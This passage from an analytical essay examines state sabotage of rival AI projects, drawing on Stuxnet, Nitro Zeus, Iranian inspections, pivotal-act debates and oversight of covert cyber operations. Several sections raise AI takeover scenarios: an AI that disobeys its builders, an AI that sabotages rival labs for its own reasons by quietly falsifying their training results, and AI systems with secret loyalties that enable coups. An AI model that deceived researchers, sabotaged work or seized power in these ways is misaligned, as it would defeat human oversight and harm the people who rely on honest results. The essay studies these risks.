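Iran had begun to connect inspectors with saboteurs well before the agreement. In August 2012 explosions cut the power lines to Fordow, and IAEA inspectors asked for an unannounced visit the next day. Fereydoun Abbasi Davani, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He offered no proof, but he had survived the 2010 bombing in Tehran, so his suspicion isn't surprising.

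Later attacks did more practical harm. Days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted in 2015 unless sanctions were lifted. Iran ended those inspections the following February. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras, said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used them, and did not let the agency install new ones until December. Iran was also angry about American sanctions and may have used the attacks as an excuse, but inspectors still lost track of how many centrifuge parts it was making.

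The bombing of June 2025 did the most damage to inspections. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA the day after the ceasefire, and the agency has not been able to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium since. It would be unfair to blame Stuxnet for this, because open war had a much larger effect than covert sabotage. But MAIM's escalation ladder also ends in bombing, and Iran is the only country where anyone has escalated that far after a long period of inspections.

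An AI developer would have similar reasons to distrust inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying the locations of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers, but both measures would help a rival choose targets. Mueller notes that, in general, openness can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit, without describing its buildings or software. Even so, a government would take a considerable risk by letting them in while the other side was still threatening to destroy the facilities they inspected.

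## Could the means of stopping rivals be turned to domination?

A government or company that could disable every rival AI project could also keep its rivals from ever catching up. It might start sabotaging them for safety, then continue after the danger had passed while building its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the worst outcome a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leave their fate "subject to its will". They add that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. They propose sabotage as a defense against such a monopoly, but the leading AI power could use sabotage to create one. This is a serious concern because RAND found that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

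### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that someone will have to stop all the other projects. The argument in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. About two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. If the leaders all hold back, they only gain time, because chips and methods keep improving and weaker developers eventually catch up.
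3. A leader that builds only a weak, harmless AI doesn't stop the others either.
4. So the leader has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, one that would stop every other AI project, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take. He also argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because any AI that could stop every other project could also kill everyone, even if its builders had designed it not to.

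A simple calculation supports his view of the power required. If a saboteur has an independent chance *q* of stopping each of *n* projects, its chance of stopping them all is *q*ⁿ. With ten projects and a 90% chance for each, that is only about 35%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the saboteur would need about a 99% chance with each one, whereas Stuxnet destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at a single plant.

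Yudkowsky worries mainly that an AI powerful enough to stop rival projects would disobey its builders. But an obedient one would also be dangerous, since its owners could order it to do things other than stopping rivals. A government could also seize it from the company that built it.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of this argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But Critch disagrees that the first developer should therefore shut down the other projects by force, for instance by hacking into their computers and destroying their data.

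One objection is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Competitors who learn of it will race harder and may fear for their physical safety. The developer also has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and these employees may distrust each other. Once they have a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them.

Critch also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the developer must act alone. The developer could show its AI's abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everyone. Critch would like humanity to have some way of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI developers to prepare it.

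A commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts mostly don't believe governments will listen in time, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments will act in time. Someone who thinks they will has little reason to accept the risks of a pivotal act, but almost any risk may seem acceptable to a person who expects extinction without one.

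Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes instead that many states and companies each do part of the work. They might, for example, build a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, and what it would do to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers.

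Dividing up the construction of the network doesn't settle who can order its use. But if several governments had to approve each use, no single government could turn it on the others. Another commenter pointed out that software able to recognize a rogue AI would be complex and need regular updates, so someone could probably hack it. A hacker who controlled the network might shut down everyone's computers but their own.

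### From one plant to a whole country

While some American operators were sabotaging one Iranian enrichment plant, others were preparing a much broader cyberattack on the country, code-named Nitro Zeus. The documentary *Zero Days* and a New York Times investigation made the plan public in February 2016. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reports that it would have disabled Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid.

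Nitro Zeus began under Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010, when American officials thought Israel might well bomb Iran and draw the United States into a war. It was meant to give Obama an option short of full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies. The planners put it aside after the 2015 nuclear deal.

American intelligence agencies also developed a follow-up worm to Stuxnet for the underground plant at Fordow. They apparently intended a much more obvious attack, which would have destroyed the circuits that powered the centrifuges and their controllers.

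This plan went further than ordinary preparation for a war that might never happen, because the US had already broken into Iran's systems. BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack* (2016), based on an advance viewing of the film and its research notes, reports that operators checked their access almost every night. The film's sources described hundreds of staff and hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Times reported thousands of staff and tens of millions of dollars.

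Some of the people involved were alarmed. One told the filmmakers that an attempt to shut down part of the grid could accidentally black out the whole country, and that some planners had no idea of the consequences. State Department officials objected to operations that might seriously affect civilians, and other agencies considered those officials a "wet blanket".

The plan shows how easily a government can go from sabotaging a weapons program to preparing attacks on a country's basic services. It is weaker evidence that anyone wanted to dominate Iran, because the attacks were meant for use in a war and nobody ordered them.

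American forces have since used cyberattacks of this kind. In June 2025 they disrupted Iranian air defenses during the bombing of the nuclear sites, according to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026). Officials say a cyber operation cut power to Venezuela's capital in January 2026, when American commandos captured President Nicolás Maduro. Cyber Command then attacked Iranian communications and sensors at the start of the 2026 war. No public evidence connects these attacks to the access prepared for Nitro Zeus, much of which had probably stopped working by then.

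The Venezuelan operation comes closest to the feared domination because it helped remove a foreign leader, though commandos carried out the removal. Lawfare notes that such cyberattacks can make much difference only for a short time after a war starts, and a former operator told Breaking Defense (2026) that cyberattacks probably played no part in disrupting Iran's air defenses that year.

### Tools and access that outlast their purpose

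The payload that attacked Natanz was useless elsewhere, but its makers could reuse the software around it. Kaspersky Lab concluded in 2011 that the platform behind Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu was probably used to build at least three other programs. In 2012 it found Gauss, which shared a platform with the spying program Flame and collected login details for Lebanese banks. In 2015 it reported that a new version of Duqu had infected computers at places where diplomats were negotiating the Iran nuclear deal. Many suspected Israel, which denied involvement.

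These programs were used for spying and, as far as anyone knows, did no physical damage. They still show that such tools can be put to uses far from their original purpose. Stuxnet was supposed to buy time for negotiations, and related software was later used to spy on the negotiators.

Access gained to monitor a network can also be used later to attack it. *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, 2020) explains that American law treats breaking into a foreign network as intelligence collection if that is the main purpose, even when officials can foresee using the same access for an attack. They need separate authority only when they decide to attack, and by then the hardest part of the work may be done. An agency that had entered every foreign AI company's network to watch for dangerous projects would be well placed to sabotage harmless ones too.

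### Who may order an attack

Under the rules that applied to Nitro Zeus, only the president could authorize an offensive cyberattack. The Trump administration loosened those rules in 2018 with a directive, NSPM-13, that let the president delegate authority over time-sensitive military operations to the secretary of defense. Members of Congress waited more than 17 months to see the directive, according to MeriTalk. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said after reading it that he was more confident it contained the necessary checks.

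Also in 2018, an order from Trump gave the CIA much more freedom to carry out its own covert cyberattacks. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020) reports that such operations had taken months or even years to approve under Obama but could now go from idea to approval in weeks, often without going to the National Security Council. The order also relaxed the limits on attacking banks, and on attacking charities and media organizations suspected of working for foreign spies. Former officials said some in the administration saw the wider pressure campaign against Iran as "regime destabilization".

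Earlier secret orders of this kind had set a goal, such as keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The 2018 order instead authorized a method, covert action in cyberspace, according to a Yahoo News report quoted in Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020). An order to use cyberattacks has no natural end, whereas an order to stop Iran's bomb does, even if officials argue about when they have reached it.

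In the same year, Congress loosened the rules for secret military cyberattacks, which no longer need the written presidential approval that covert action requires. Congress still requires the president or the secretary of defense to approve them, and the secretary must notify the Armed Services Committees within 48 hours of most attacks outside war zones. Chesney considers this system effective overall, but notes that no American law flatly forbids planting malware in another country's power grid.

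Trump's 2025 tax and spending law set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026). The national cyber strategy of March 2026 treats such operations as a routine tool, though The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes this as a gradual change that also continued under Biden.

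In August 2026 Trump ordered a program for private companies to help attack foreign criminal groups. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that the government must approve every operation and each company must post a $1 million bond. The program doesn't cover rival states or AI developers, but it gives more organizations experience with such attacks, under rules that a later president could extend to other targets.

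In June 2025, however, a congressional committee chairman complained that the rules still kept Cyber Command from responding properly to Russian and Chinese hacking (DefenseScoop, 2025).

### Stopping a rival is not ruling it

Stuxnet is a poor example of domination. It broke some centrifuges, but Iran kept its government, enriched more uranium and attacked American banks. Domination takes more than breaking things, because a ruler needs people to follow orders, and that usually requires police, soldiers and officials. The United States does not control Iran even after two bombing campaigns and the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

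A monopoly on a powerful weapon doesn't have to lead to domination either. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, though some people wanted it to. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

Superintelligence might be different, because its owner could use it to develop every later weapon faster. A state that kept improving its AI while holding others back could eventually be strong enough to rule them. How strong depends on how well the sabotage works. Suppose two countries start with equal AI capability, by some measure, and each would normally double it every year:

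- If one attack delays the rival by six months, the leader stays about 1.4 times as far along.
- If constant sabotage makes the rival take 18 months to double, the leader is about three times as far along after five years.
- If the rival cannot progress at all, the leader is 32 times as far along after five years.

Stuxnet resembles the first case, and even the whole campaign against Iran was probably no better than the second. Domination through sabotage would require something close to the third. A pivotal act would require the same, so it is hard to design a pivotal act that would work but could not also be used for domination.

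### What advanced AI could change

Attacking one plant with Stuxnet took specialists years of work. If AI could do most of that work, a state might write a separate attack for every rival data center. At $1 billion each, the low end of the disputed estimate for Stuxnet, twenty attacks would cost $20 billion. If AI cut the cost by 99%, they would cost $200 million, a fifth of what the 2025 law set aside.

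But AI may not make every part of an attack cheaper. If half the cost was for spies and physical access, and AI could reduce only the other half, the twenty attacks would still cost about $10 billion. Recruiting more spies is also harder than copying software. Defenders would have AI too, although a state with a large lead might have much better AI than its victims.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in issue 457 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that an AI might do the sabotage for its own reasons. He wrote that the fast16 malware resembles how a superintelligence might prevent others from being created, and that it might care about "AI non-proliferation" as much as nuclear states care about nuclear non-proliferation. He compared fast16 to the alien technology in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* that ruins physics experiments so that humanity cannot advance.

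Fast16 itself could not be used for domination, since it falsified only a narrow set of explosion simulations. But a similar method could be used against AI research. An AI with access to a rival laboratory's computers might make good training methods score slightly worse than bad ones, so that the researchers would abandon them. Deceiving a whole field would be harder. Fast16 had to deceive only one organization, but AI researchers in different companies and countries test each other's published methods, and the saboteur would have to corrupt nearly all of those tests consistently.

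AI could also remove the need for human cooperation. Nitro Zeus took at least hundreds of people, some of whom objected and later talked to a filmmaker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that people trying to seize power have always needed many helpers, whom advanced AI could replace. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that their developers built in, and small groups with exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

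They are mostly concerned with coups at home, whereas sabotage of AI projects is usually about foreign rivals. But a leader who had a hacking AI for stopping foreign projects could also use it against domestic companies, journalists or the opposition, with fewer staff in a position to refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included AI companies among those who might seize power, so the risk doesn't come only from governments.

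### Which safeguards did the Iranian operation have?

| Safeguard | In the operation against Natanz | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authorization | Two presidents approved it personally | No government defended it as lawful under international law |
| Legislative oversight | The law required notice to Congress's intelligence committees | What their members learned, and when |
| Allied consent | Israel was a full partner | The Dutch government apparently didn't know, and Britain won't comment |
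| Expiry dates | Known versions stopped spreading on set dates | The attackers could release new versions |
| Narrow targeting | The payload checked for the right equipment | The worm still infected about 100,000 computers |

Congress has required written presidential approval for covert action since 1974, so that a president cannot deny knowing about it. According to Chesney, the requirement also encourages officials to weed out reckless plans. The need for approval from Bush and Obama checked their subordinates but could not restrain the presidents themselves.

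Overseeing covert programs like Stuxnet was Congress's job, and it is unclear how well Congress could do it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2012 that she had learned more from David Sanger's book than she had as chairman. The book also covered other secret programs, so her remark doesn't prove that the committee was uninformed about Stuxnet.

Joint control with an ally may have failed too. BuzzFeed News reports that the United States and Israel each had full access to the worm's source code and that, according to the film's sources, Israel released a more aggressive version without American agreement. The forensic evidence doesn't establish who released which version. But if two partners each hold a complete copy of a weapon, neither can veto the other's decision to use it.

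The film also reports that intelligence from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, helped deploy Stuxnet. GCHQ declined to say whether it had agreed to that use. In a 2013 memo, the NSA expected GCHQ's director to ask how the NSA would keep British data from reaching others, such as Israel, who might use it in lethal operations. An ally that shares intelligence evidently cannot count on controlling how it is used.

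Stuxnet's expiry dates limited copies of the worm but not the campaign, and its target check did not stop the same governments from preparing attacks on Iran's power grid.

Better safeguards would have to restrict the people who control the tools. A legislature could authorize sabotage of a specific kind of AI project for a limited time, after which the agency would have to give up its access unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Several governments could each hold part of the means of attack, so none could use it alone. Both measures would delay an attack, which is a serious drawback if a dangerous project might finish within months. Lawmakers and allies would also need to know enough about the operation to notice misuse, and each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

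They would have to put these measures in place before anyone gained a decisive lead. A state that had already disabled every rival's AI could ignore its allies' objections, and a leader who had replaced disobedient officials with AI might be able to ignore the legislature as well.
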